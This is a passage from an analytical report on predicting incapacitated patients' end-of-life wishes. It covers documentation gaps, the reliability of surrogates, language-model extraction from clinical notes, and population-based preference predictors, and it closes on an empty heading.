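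The person who decided on a do-not-resuscitate order may not be the patient. *Do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation decision-making process*, a review of research from several countries, describes doctors who mostly regarded the order as their own professional decision. In one study in the review, no patient with such an order had personally given written consent. In another, patients' stated preferences disagreed with the code status on their charts in 23.7 per cent of cases, rising to 40 per cent among patients with an advance directive.

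More detailed orders have their own problems. *Partial Codes Risk Whole Confusion* examined 15 orders, for 12 mostly teenage patients, that allowed some resuscitation measures and ruled out others. Only 53 per cent of the records mentioned a discussion of every element of the order. Two patients also had a separate form on file requesting full treatment, which contradicted the order.

### Why missing records are not random

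Often there is no record to interpret. *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease* covers 85 people who arrived at an emergency department. Researchers found a code status for 31 of them, and only 13 of those records included an account of the conversation behind it. They found no code status for the other 54 after searching for up to 15 minutes.

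A missing record doesn't mean the patient had no wish. *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients’ “Do Not Attempt Resuscitation” orders* cites a Japanese hospital study of 124 patients, in which 113 families had confirmed a DNR decision aloud and no patient had a signed order.

Whether a preference reaches the record depends heavily on where the patient is and who is with her, so recorded preferences may not represent patients fairly. In one of the studies covered by *Healthcare Received in the Last Months of Life in Portugal*, staff had recorded preferences for 66.7 per cent of patients in a palliative care unit and 4.2 per cent in internal medicine. *Telemedicine-based serious illness conversations, healthcare utilization, and end of life care* analysed 634 video or telephone visits by people with advanced lung cancer. Doctors documented some part of a conversation about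 serious illness in 29.7 per cent of them. The odds were 1.66 times as high when family members were present, 2.23 times as high for men, and 5.42 times as high when the cancer was new or progressing.

These are only associations, but a randomised trial shows that clinical practice affects what gets recorded. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 150 seriously ill patients to usual care or to a programme that prompted them and their clinicians to talk about goals of care. The prompts significantly increased the number of documented discussions. Because assignment was random, differences in patients' wishes are unlikely to explain the increase.

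A missing refusal can therefore be stronger evidence on one ward than on another. Suppose that the Portuguese percentages also apply to refusals, and that patients who would accept treatment never have a refusal on file. In the palliative care unit, a missing refusal then has a ratio of about 0.33, which is fairly good evidence that the patient would accept. In internal medicine the ratio is 0.96, so a missing refusal is almost no evidence. A program that pools records from both wards without noting the ward would misjudge how strong this evidence is.

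Records also go out of date, and the latest entry may show only what the person wanted when someone last asked. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) note in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that care planning often becomes a single form-filling event, because the documents are hard to retrieve and share and many people don't know they can revise them.

### Gaps between ethnic groups

Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) suggests historical mistrust, gaps in communication and different cultural values as possible reasons. He also warns that medical records reflect the institution's perspective and often record marginalised patients' preferences incompletely.

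Orders alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose that 30 per cent of white patients and 18 per cent of Black patients at a hospital have a DNR order. Either of these invented histories would produce those figures:

- In both groups, 60 per cent would refuse CPR, but doctors write an order for half of the white refusers and only 30 per cent of the Black refusers.
- Doctors write an order for half of the refusers in each group, but 60 per cent of white patients and 36 per cent of Black patients would refuse.

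A program trained on the orders would predict fewer refusals among Black patients in both cases. In the first case, the gap would come from a failure to ask rather than a difference in preference. In the second, the difference is real, and forcing the two rates to be equal would misrepresent Black patients, an error Ahmad calls "moral homogenization". He suggests separating legitimate causes of the gap, such as cultural values, from illegitimate ones, such as biased documentation. To do that, researchers would have to ask patients from both groups directly, including those with no order.

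A preference based on mistrust fits neither case. A woman who wants CPR because she suspects doctors would give up on her too early has a real preference, but she might choose differently with a doctor she trusted.

### Writing for an audience

Emails and posts avoid some of these problems, since no clinician has to decide to create them. But people write them for particular readers. Earp and colleagues would include such material in a predictor's training data, and they report their critics' objections. Rahimzadeh observes that many people post only the version of their lives they want others to see, and Ballantyne and Style also describe posts as curated. Gligorov and Randall add that fear of reprimand and judgment influences the preferences people express in public on subjects other than the end of life.

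Earp and colleagues accept that people often present themselves selectively online, but reply that a predictor could supplement or replace social media with interviews, questionnaires and health records. They add that some people express themselves more freely online than face to face, and that those who say they do may leave detectable signs of it. In a study they cite (Seidman, 2014), such people posted on Facebook more often and more revealingly, even after controlling for time spent on the site. Earp and colleagues also argue that traditional care planning has the same weakness, because a patient may stress her religion or her devotion to her family to please whoever is listening.

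The last reply is right that every source involves some self-presentation. But a planning conversation is at least about treatment, so even a polished answer is relevant, while a sincere post about a holiday is no evidence of what someone would want if they needed a ventilator. Seidman's finding about how people post is weaker support than it looks, because it doesn't show that the more open posters would choose in hospital what their posts suggest.

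A sincere post can still be weak evidence of what treatment someone would want. Suppose a man with cancer tells the hundreds of people who raised money for him that he is going to beat it. He may mean it, but nearly anyone in his position would write the same, including people who would refuse a ventilator, so the post barely helps predict whether he would accept one. A private message telling his sister "I only did the last round of chemo for Mum" is much stronger evidence that he wouldn't want more chemotherapy, because few people who wanted more would write it. To judge either message, a reader needs to know who received it and what prompted it.

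### A hundred posts expressing one belief

Social media can supply a great many statements, but counting them can mislead. Suppose a woman has posted a hundred times that people should be allowed to die naturally. In this invented example, 30 per cent of people who would refuse a ventilator hold this belief, as do 20 per cent of people who would accept one. Among people who hold the belief, 90 per cent post about it at least once, as do 10 per cent of everyone else, perhaps to support a friend.

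Then 34 per cent of refusers have such a post (27 believers and 7 others), compared with 26 per cent of accepters (18 believers and 8 others), so the ratio for one post is 34 ÷ 26, or about 1.3. A program that treated all hundred posts as independent would multiply together a hundred of these ratios and get odds of several hundred billion to one in favour of refusal.

The correct ratio is at most 1.5, because any number of posts can only establish that she holds the belief, and the belief is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 times as common among refusers as among accepters. The first post already provided most of that evidence. The limit of 1.5 assumes that believers who would refuse post as often as believers who would accept. If those who would refuse post more, the number of posts is also some evidence, but much less than counting each of the hundred posts separately would suggest.

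Repeated statements in other records may also come from a single source. If the same sentence appears in ten hospital notes, clinicians may have written it after one conversation and copied it into the other nine. A husband's memory of his wife's views may come from reading her posts. A different kind of evidence, such as her keeping the same view after her own stay in intensive care, would usually add more than another repetition.

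### One refusal, several explanations

Actions seem less open to posturing than words. Mr Novak, a hypothetical 70-year-old patient, turned down heart valve replacement surgery four years ago. His chart records only "patient declined surgery", not his reason. He is now unconscious, and surgeons think the same operation could save him.

| Why he may have refused | What he would probably choose now | What would help to check |
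|---|---|---|
| He didn't want major surgery to prolong his life | Refusal | Whether he turned down other major treatments, and his reasons |
| He was terrified of the anaesthetic | Refusal, though perhaps one he would regret | Whether he accepted procedures without one, and how he later spoke of his decision |
| He thought that half of patients die in the operation | Acceptance, once he knew the real figure | What the surgeon told him, and what he told his family |
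| He couldn't afford the bill or the time off work | Acceptance, if money is no longer a problem | His insurance and job at the time, and whether he took free treatment |

A longer history of choices would help, but it can't settle the question without some assumption about how he makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner* p contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and errors, and turns those scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and looks for a planner and reward function that would produce it, so that p(R) = π.

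Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the scores are. For Mr Novak's refusal, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

- He scores refusal at 1 and surgery at −1, and picks the option with the higher score.
- He scores refusal at −1 and surgery at 1, and picks the option with the lower score.
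- He scores both at 0, and refuses regardless of the scores.

Collecting more behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Reversing both the scores and the planner takes only a short extra instruction and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the opposite preference is about as simple as the true one. The third pair is among the simplest of all, since it copies the behaviour without explaining it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any realistic account of a person is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

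An observer therefore has to bring in *normative assumptions* about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake, because behaviour alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard this as hopeless, since people often agree about one another's motives and so must share many of these assumptions. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a doctor may not share the assumptions of a patient from another culture.

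The ordinary errors in the table can greatly change the likelihood ratio of Mr Novak's refusal. Suppose that 95 per cent of people whose values are against the operation would refuse it. The ratio then depends on what share of people whose values favour it refuse anyway, because of fear, misinformation or cost. If 5 per cent do, his refusal has a ratio of 19 as evidence that his values are against surgery. If 40 per cent do, perhaps because few patients at that hospital have insurance, the ratio is about 2.4.

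Economists who infer preferences from choices make the same kind of assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation but point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that the person wanted to fail. A patient who misses three chemotherapy appointments may not want the treatment, or may have no way of getting to them.

The surgeon could have narrowed down the possible reasons for Mr Novak's refusal four years ago by asking what he thought would happen if he had the operation, whether he would have it if it were free, and whether anything would change his mind. Interpreting his answers would also require assumptions, chiefly that he understood the questions and answered honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can shift with trivial details such as the order of the questions. These assumptions are still easier to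 check than a guess about why he refused.

### Finding wishes in clinical notes

If clinicians wrote down a patient's reasons, software may be able to find them. This is *extraction*, because the answer is already in the record, where a nurse can check it. Prediction concerns a choice that the record doesn't contain.

The easiest task is detecting that a conversation took place. *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model in measuring documented goals-of-care discussions* tested Llama 3.3, a publicly available language model, without any training examples for the task. Documented discussions made up less than 1 per cent of the text and appeared in the records of 23 to 37 per cent of patients. Given one case with a documented discussion and one without, the model ranked the case with the discussion higher 97.9 per cent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases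 that are correct with the share of real cases found, was 0.83 out of 1. An older type of model trained on 4,642 hand-labelled notes did about equally well.

*Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* observes that it is harder to tell what the patient wanted. In *Disparities in Advance Care Planning*, Ji, Albashayreh and Gilbertson-White (2025) used a specialised model to sort the preferences in 3.6 million notes on 14,729 older adults into comfort only, life-sustaining treatment only, mixed or none. They report that the model was 90.91 per cent accurate.

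Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, asked the language model Mistral 24.07 to summarise 100 notes and compared its summaries with those of nurses. They scored the similarity in meaning, where 1 is the closest match:

| Information | Similarity to nurses' summaries |
|---|---|
| Code status | 0.814 |
| Directives and other forms | 0.781 |
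| Patient's priorities | 0.770 |
| Who should decide for the patient | 0.609 |

These figures measure similarity, not accuracy. "Wants CPR" and "does not want CPR" could score as similar because they share most of their words, but confusing them would be disastrous. A doctor rated a sample of the model's and the nurses' summaries without knowing which were which, giving the model's an average of 3 out of 5 and the nurses' an average of 4. Llama 3.3 and Mistral 24.07 both date from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

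A model can also identify a patient's wishes and then make little use of them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four language models cases built from real clinical notes and varied the statements about the patient's values. All four models acknowledged the values every time. Three always reported that the values had influenced their recommendation, and the fourth did so in 95.2 per cent of trials. But on the study's index of how far the recommendations moved, statements about risk tolerance scored 0.31 and statements about autonomy only 0.09.

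Scores for extraction and prediction can't be compared directly, even when they look similar. Ji and colleagues report 90.91 per cent for sorting notes, which is an extraction task. In the study by Sim and colleagues, which tested prediction, 15 people trained a software agent to make CPR decisions for them in imagined scenarios and agreed with it 86.7 per cent of the time. Even perfect extraction would reproduce the errors in the record. In the study where stated preferences and code status disagreed in 23.7 per cent of cases, a program that copied every code status correctly would still have misreported what nearly a quarter of the patients wanted.

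## Testing a prediction when the true answer cannot be observed

Nobody can check a prediction about S against her records, as a nurse can check an extracted statement, and S can't supply the answer herself. Earp and colleagues list four obstacles, which apply to a relative's guess as much as to a machine's:

1. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, or of how she thought about the question, before she lost capacity.
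2. She can't confirm the answer now, although anything she can still express may be a clue to her earlier preferences.
3. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, or if she never regains capacity, nobody can ask her afterwards.
4. If she does recover, her answer may not be the one she would have given before. Serious illness can change what a person values so deeply that some philosophers call it a transformative experience.

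The third obstacle makes one kind of mistake harder to detect than the other. A patient treated against her wishes may recover and complain, but a patient who dies because doctors wrongly withheld treatment cannot. A hospital that judged a predictor by patient feedback would therefore learn almost nothing about the predictor's most serious errors.

Earp and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from incapacity itself, so changing the decision standard or the tool would not remove it. They recommend using the best available approximations to compare the methods.

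### Asking people who can still answer

Researchers usually approximate this test with two people, one who has capacity and one who might become her surrogate. They describe a hypothetical illness and ask the first person whether she would want a treatment such as a ventilator. They separately ask the second person to predict her answer. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the actual answers. To test a program, researchers give it the scenario and some information about the first person, then score its predictions the same way.

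*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006), the best-known review of this research, covered 16 studies. They presented 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and produced 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 per cent of the time. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life.

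In these studies, surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those a state's ranking of relatives would have picked, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

The 68 per cent figure is an average over easy and hard questions. In a subset of scenarios that mostly involved the patient's current health or familiar situations such as coma and CPR, surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Phillips and Wendler describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when a scenario involves a large change in the patient's health. *Family decision making at end of life*, another review, found higher accuracy in extreme scenarios and when people had to choose between two options. A researcher can therefore raise the score considerably by choosing easier questions, so two predictors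 should be compared only on the same questions.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, 26 of which examined how well surrogates predict a patient's preferences or values. Among studies that reported a percentage, the median accuracy was 71 per cent, and about half fell between 64 and 75 per cent. The full range was 33 to 100 per cent. The 100 per cent figure came from an experimental group of only eight patient-surrogate pairs, in which the surrogates had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and the patients had only three kinds of care to choose from.

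This median gives a study of 14 pairs as much weight as one of 2,750, and it mixes predictions about treatment with predictions about values and places of care. It isn't evidence that surrogates predict more accurately for people with dementia than for people with other illnesses. Clayton and colleagues found no study that evaluated whether 71 per cent is high or low.

Accuracy scores also depend on how researchers count "I don't know" answers. Clayton and colleagues list two analyses by Moorman, each of 2,750 pairs and apparently of the same data. In the first, surrogates were wrong in 12 to 22 per cent of cases and uncertain in 11 to 16 per cent, which left 62 to 77 per cent correct. The second reported 74 and 87 per cent correct, which is almost exactly what the first analysis gives if uncertain answers are excluded.

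Johansson and Broström criticise researchers for counting an uncertain answer as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, on the grounds that hospitals treat by default. They found this third practice in a significant number of studies. A surrogate who admits he has no idea then gets credit for an accurate prediction whenever the patient wanted treatment. The default may explain what the hospital would do, but not what the surrogate believes. A test of software could make the same mistake by counting every abstention as "accept".

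### Are these studies about substituted judgment at all?

Broström and Johansson (2009), in *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments*, object to the whole method. Broström summarises their argument in four steps:

1. Substituted judgment concerns a hypothetical decision, which nobody can observe. The studies compare predictions with something else.
2. Once someone specifies the circumstances that the standard leaves open, they may be very different from those of a volunteer filling in a questionnaire.
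3. They should in fact be more favourable. The surrogate should ask what the patient would decide if she knew the relevant facts, had thought the matter through and wasn't unduly influenced by other people.
4. Surrogates may be better at identifying that decision than at predicting the patient's actual answers.

They conclude that no study of this design could show that surrogates cannot follow the standard, though other kinds of study might provide relevant evidence.

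Suppose that, some years before her stroke, Mrs Lind told a researcher she would want CPR because she believed it usually works, while her daughter predicted that she would refuse it. The researcher would record the prediction as an error because it did not match Mrs Lind's answer. But if Mrs Lind would have refused CPR once she learned the real chance of survival, her daughter correctly predicted her informed decision.

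The first three steps are persuasive, at least to anyone who accepts that the patient's choice should be an informed one. The fourth is only a possibility. Phillips and Wendler set out the more usual inference, that surrogates who often wrongly predict the choices people actually make are unlikely to do well at predicting choices those people never made. Both tasks require much the same knowledge of the patient, and a real emergency adds stress and uncertainty that the questionnaire lacks.

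The fourth step would require patients' stated answers to differ from their informed decisions in many cases. If the two match in 90 per cent of cases, a surrogate's accuracy in predicting one can differ from their accuracy in predicting the other by at most 10 percentage points. A surrogate who is right about 68 per cent of stated answers would then be right about between 58 and 78 per cent of informed decisions. For accuracy on informed decisions to be 90 per cent, stated answers and informed decisions would have to differ in at least 22 per cent of cases, and surrogates' predictions would have to match the informed decision in nearly all of them.

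Differences of that size may exist for some treatments. In Murphy and colleagues' study, learning the chance of survival lowered the share of older patients who wanted CPR by 19 percentage points, so at least 19% of them changed their answers. Researchers could use this effect to test the fourth step by recording each patient's first answer, explaining the facts, allowing a few days for thought, and asking again in private. If surrogates predicted the second answer better than the first, that would be some evidence for Broström and Johansson's suggestion. The second answer would still be about an imagined illness, so their first step would remain.

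Another reply is to change the surrogate's task. Egonsson (2010), in *Some comments on the substituted judgement standard*, proposes that the surrogate should infer what the patient actually thought about such decisions. The scenario studies would then measure something much closer to the surrogate's task, because a volunteer's answer is evidence of what she actually thinks. But if a patient never thought about feeding tubes, the surrogate would have nothing to infer.

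The critics have since taken a milder view of the evidence. *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* (Johansson and Broström, 2016) mentions the methodological problems but accepts that the studies indicate accuracy that is "not that impressive". That seems right, because the studies make it hard to believe that surrogates are excellent at substituted judgment, even though they don't measure it directly.

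The objection applies to machines too. A program that predicts 85 per cent of questionnaire answers has not necessarily made accurate substituted judgments in 85 per cent of cases. It may even have an unfair advantage over relatives, because it can learn from training questionnaires how people respond to a particular wording, including their mistakes. A daughter who considers what her mother would want if fully informed loses points when that differs from her mother's questionnaire answer, even though she is arguably applying the standard correctly.

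### What "always yes" would score

If 65 per cent of patients want a treatment, someone who has never met them and always answers "yes" will be right 65 per cent of the time. If a surrogate is right 68 per cent of the time on the same question, knowing the patient has improved accuracy by 3 percentage points out of a possible 35.

The comparison has to be made separately for each scenario. If 90 per cent of people want treatment in one scenario and 10 per cent in another, always predicting "yes" scores 50 per cent over the two. Predicting the more popular answer in each scenario scores 90 per cent, even though it also requires no knowledge of the individual.

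*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of acute stroke, put four scenarios to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. The main treatment was tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 per cent of the time overall, but the reported answers show that in three of the four scenarios they would have done better by giving the most popular answer every time.

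| Choice | Surrogates correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% (tPA) |
| A procedure to remove the clot, or tPA | 87% | 90.5% (tPA) |
| Joining a standard randomised trial, or tPA | 74% | 78.5% (tPA) |

Only five patients refused tPA in the first scenario, and surrogates correctly predicted one of those refusals. The study also measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often patients and surrogates each said yes. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

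The surrogates' predictions may still have carried some information. In the second scenario, surrogates predicted that the patient would want the procedure for 2 of the 19 patients who did (11 per cent) and for 9 of the 181 who did not (5 per cent). A prediction of "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, although a figure based on two people is very imprecise. It roughly doubles the probability that the patient wants the procedure, from 9.5 to 18 per cent. "No" is still the better guess at 18 per cent, so the information doesn't improve the accuracy score. Researchers should report likelihood ratios as well as accuracy, because evidence too weak to change the best guess on its own may still matter when combined with a directive or a remembered conversation.

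A test of the predictor should report the two kinds of error separately: predicting acceptance for someone who would refuse, and predicting refusal for someone who would accept. A rule that always predicts "yes" is right about everyone who would accept and wrong about everyone who would refuse, but its overall score of 65 per cent doesn't show this. The two errors can also differ in the harm they cause. When a prediction is uncertain, Johansson and Broström would generally avoid enrolling people without capacity in research that won't benefit them, because wrongly enrolling someone risks harming or using them, whereas wrongly leaving them out doesn't. With life-sustaining treatment, either error can cause serious harm, and a single accuracy score gives every error the same weight.

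Some of what surrogates know about a patient's preferences may come from belonging to the same family, generation or religion. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues, 2019), a study of 90 pairs of relatives, raises this possibility. One simple check would be to also score each surrogate's predictions against the answers of another patient of similar age and background. If a husband's predictions about his wife fit the other patient equally well, they show no knowledge specific to her.

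### What a perfect predictor would score

A score below the base rate isn't worth taking seriously. The highest possible score may be well below 100 per cent, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The studies of stability found many changed answers, some probably due to inattention or mood rather than a change of mind.

Suppose that people asked the same question twice repeat their answer 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each person has a settled disposition to accept or refuse, and that each answer matches it with probability *a*. Two answers agree if both match the disposition or if neither does. If errors are independent, and equally likely for people disposed to accept and to refuse, then:

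*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.8

This gives *a* ≈ 0.89. (The other solution, 0.11, would mean that people usually answer against their own disposition.) A predictor that knew everyone's disposition perfectly would therefore match about 89 per cent of their answers. The other 11 per cent would count as errors, even though the predictor had the person's disposition right.

The same assumptions allow a correction to the surrogates' score. Let *p* be the share of patients whose disposition the surrogate identifies correctly. His prediction matches the patient's answer if both are right about the disposition or both are wrong:

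0.89*p* + 0.11(1 − *p*) = 0.68

This gives *p* ≈ 0.73, so noise in the patients' answers would explain about 5 of the 32 points by which surrogates fall short. Dividing 68 by 80 gives 85 per cent, which overstates the surrogates' accuracy. The same method would put the accuracy of a coin toss at 62.5 per cent instead of 50.

Earp and colleagues compare one language model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. The comparison is useful, but on these assumptions a predictor could exceed the repeat rate. If people's earlier answers match their later ones 80 per cent of the time, an ideal predictor would match the later ones 89 per cent of the time, because the earlier answers contain errors that the predictor would not make.

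All of this assumes that everyone has a settled disposition. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of people have a firm view and always repeat it, while the other 40 per cent have no view and answer at random. The random group will repeat themselves half the time, so the overall repeat rate is again 80 per cent. But the best possible predictor now scores only 80 per cent, because it gets the first group right and half of the second. For the second group, the right prediction is that they have no settled preference. Asking each person three or four times, with different wordings, would help separate these cases.

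The interval between the questions also affects the estimated ceiling. People asked again after a week may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the ceiling look too high. Some will have changed their minds after two years, and treating those changes as noise makes the ceiling look too low for a test conducted on the day of the first answer.

The two corrections can be combined. If the base rate were 65 per cent and the ceiling 89 per cent, a surrogate who scored 68 per cent would have gained 3 of the 24 points available above the base rate, or about an eighth. These limits are illustrative and don't come from the 16 studies, but they show why a score of 68 or 71 per cent can't be interpreted until someone has measured the actual base rate and ceiling.

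### Asking shortly before and after incapacity

Healthy volunteers differ greatly from the patients whose preferences need predicting, so Earp and colleagues suggest questioning people shortly before they lose capacity and again after they recover.

Someone awaiting major surgery has more reason to think about a ventilator than a volunteer imagining one, and her answer has less time to go out of date. But researchers may have little opportunity to ask her. Phillips and Wendler cite a study in which 47 per cent of people over 65 needed a surrogate to make decisions within 48 hours of admission to hospital. Researchers would often have to ask earlier, at an outpatient appointment or a visit before a planned operation. They would also need many interviews if they can't tell in advance who will lose capacity. If 5 per cent of the group lose it during the study, 2,000 interviews produce 100 useful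 cases.

The predictor must use only material from before the loss of capacity. A hospital note from the following week may record that the family has agreed to comfort care because "this is what she wanted". A program that uses that note is copying someone else's conclusion, so its score would not measure its ability to predict.

A study that relies on patients' answers after recovery needs a comparison group. In an invented example, 65 per cent of patients who lose and regain capacity give the same answer as before, compared with 80 per cent of similar patients who never lost it and were questioned after the same interval. The 20 per cent of answers that changed in the second group reflect ordinary inconsistency and changes of mind. The extra 15 points in the first group reflect the illness, its treatment or knowledge of how things turned out. This design still can't separate a real change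 in values from hindsight, though asking people to explain their new answers might help.

Testing a program only on patients who recover can also distort the result. For example, 100 patients might lose capacity, of whom half would refuse a treatment and half would accept it. If 10 of the refusers and 30 of the accepters recover, 75 per cent of the people who can be questioned afterwards are accepters. A program that always predicts acceptance would score 75 per cent among them but 50 per cent among all the patients. Researchers who had collected everyone's answers beforehand could detect this by comparing the answers of those who recovered with the answers of those who did not.

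### The people missing from the tests

A study that recruits people in pairs excludes anyone who has nobody to bring. It also tends to miss people who find the subject too upsetting, or whose relatives won't discuss it. Most of the research is also American. Clayton and colleagues list only seven of their 34 articles as coming from other countries.

Predictions may be less accurate for people who are more like the patients who need surrogates. In a Hong Kong study by Chau and colleagues (2010), which Clayton and colleagues include, caregivers correctly predicted preferences about residential care for 79.5 per cent of older people without cognitive impairment and 62.5 per cent of those with it. The caregivers in the second group may have known less about the person they looked after, or the older people's own answers may have been less consistent, which would lower any predictor's score. Asking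 the older people twice would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Doctors would also have little reason to consult a predictor about a patient whose wishes are obvious. Suppose a program is right in 95 per cent of easy cases and 55 per cent of hard ones, and four in five test cases are easy. It will score 87 per cent in the test, but if doctors use it only for hard cases, it will be right just 55 per cent of the time. S is a hard case because her husband and parents disagree, even though they have known her for so long. A program's score on a test made up of easy cases would be a poor guide to how well it would do with her.

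A predictor would probably be most useful for patients without relatives. For them, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise decide, often a doctor or a court-appointed guardian who has never met the patient. A predictor that did worse than most relatives could still do better than a doctor or guardian in that position.

But a program's score among people with families may not hold for people without them. Someone who lives alone may have sent fewer personal messages, and may feel differently about surviving with a severe disability if nobody is available to help at home. Researchers could test this without recruiting surrogates. They could ask people who have nobody to name as a surrogate what they would want in each scenario, then use those answers to score both the program's predictions and those of doctors given the same information.

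## Predicting from similar people

A population-based predictor (PPP) predicts a patient's choice from what similar people, while they had capacity, said they would want. It could work with little more than her age, her sex and roughly where she lives, which staff can usually find out even if she arrives at hospital unconscious, with no relatives, directive or phone.

### From a survey to a prediction

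The design that Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014, as Earp and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

1. Researchers survey a large random sample of the population. They describe various medical situations and ask which treatments each person would want.
2. They record features of each person that might help to predict the answers, such as age, gender and insurance status.
3. A computer fits a model to the data, which means finding the weight for each feature that best reproduces the survey answers.
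4. When a patient loses capacity, a clinician enters her features and her medical situation, and the model estimates how likely she is to want the treatment.

One common type of model, logistic regression, multiplies odds much as the earlier calculations for S did:

odds of refusal = starting odds × a multiplier for each feature the patient has

Suppose the model starts with odds of 0.5 that a person would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke. It multiplies those odds by 1.6 for people over 75, by 1.5 for women and by 0.5 for people who attend religious services every week. (These figures are invented.) A 77-year-old woman who doesn't attend weekly has odds of 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 1.2, or a 55 per cent probability of refusing. If she does attend weekly, the odds fall to 0.6 and the probability to 38 per cent.

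These multipliers resemble likelihood ratios, but the computer estimates them together. If older people in the survey are also more religious, it can separate the effects of age and religiosity and avoid counting the overlap twice, though it can't do this for features that nobody recorded.

The choice of features is a compromise between what predicts well and what a hospital can find out. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reviews models for the related task of forecasting how patients will rate their own health after treatment. The models performed poorly to moderately, and their most important inputs were often the same patients' answers to an earlier survey. Patients' earlier answers about treatment may likewise be important for predicting their treatment choices, but a PPP is most needed for patients who never answered a survey about them.

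### A rule that ignores the patient

The earliest versions had no fitted model. Smucker and colleagues (2000) and Houts and colleagues (2002), whom Earp and colleagues cite, compared relatives' predictions with the most common answer among patients. Shalowitz and colleagues then turned published opinion research into a rule that predicts a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise, the rule predicts that she doesn't want it.

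They applied the rule to scenarios from earlier studies of relatives acting as surrogates. It matched patients' answers in 78.5 per cent of cases, and the relatives matched them in 78.4 per cent. The rule requires a prognosis but no information about the patient's character, beliefs or even age, so it gives the same answer for everyone with the same prognosis.

The test favoured the rule somewhat. Shalowitz and colleagues left out scenarios involving health states for which they had no public opinion data. Many of the remaining scenarios said only that recovery was "unlikely", so they had the rule predict refusal whenever the description was negative. The rule can also be very sensitive to small differences in prognosis. If one of S's doctors puts her chance of regaining those abilities at half a per cent and another puts it at 2 per cent, the rule gives opposite predictions.

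Shalowitz and colleagues expected that adding patients' characteristics would make the predictions more accurate than surrogates'. Rid and Wendler's survey was meant to supply the data, but nobody tested a machine-learning predictor until 2025.

### The Swiss predictor

Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to try to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, summarises the study.

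The researchers trained three models for different situations. In the Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an AI researcher and an emergency physician discuss the paper and give examples of the data.

| Model | Information about each person |
|---|---|
| Simple | Demographic data, such as age, sex and number of children |
| Clinical | The same, plus data that a hospital record would probably contain, such as illnesses, smoking and vaccinations |
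| Personalised | All of that, plus values and character, such as how much they mind being a burden, how often they pray and how lonely they are |

Even the personalised model is a PPP in this report's terms, because it learns from other people's answers how someone with a given set of values tends to choose.

Starke and colleagues measured a best mean accuracy of 70.6 per cent using fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test, so no model was scored on people it had learned from. But all the participants came from the same survey in the same country, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work in, say, an American hospital.

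All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. According to rounded figures from the podcast conversation, the partners were right about 58 per cent of the time, the simple model more than 60 per cent and the personalised model more than 70 per cent. About 800 participants had a partner who took part, and a fair number of the partners said they didn't know.

Whether the partners or the models were more accurate could depend on how the researchers counted those answers. Suppose 58 per cent of partners were right, 22 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent didn't know (the last two figures are invented). Among partners who made a prediction, 72.5 per cent (58 out of 80) were right, which is slightly better than the best model, but the models had to give an answer for everybody.

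The abstract's conclusion that a PPP "can improve surrogate decision-making" goes further than the reported comparison, in which partners and models made their predictions separately. To support it, researchers would have to show partners the model's prediction and check whether the partners' own predictions improved.

### What 70.6 per cent could mean

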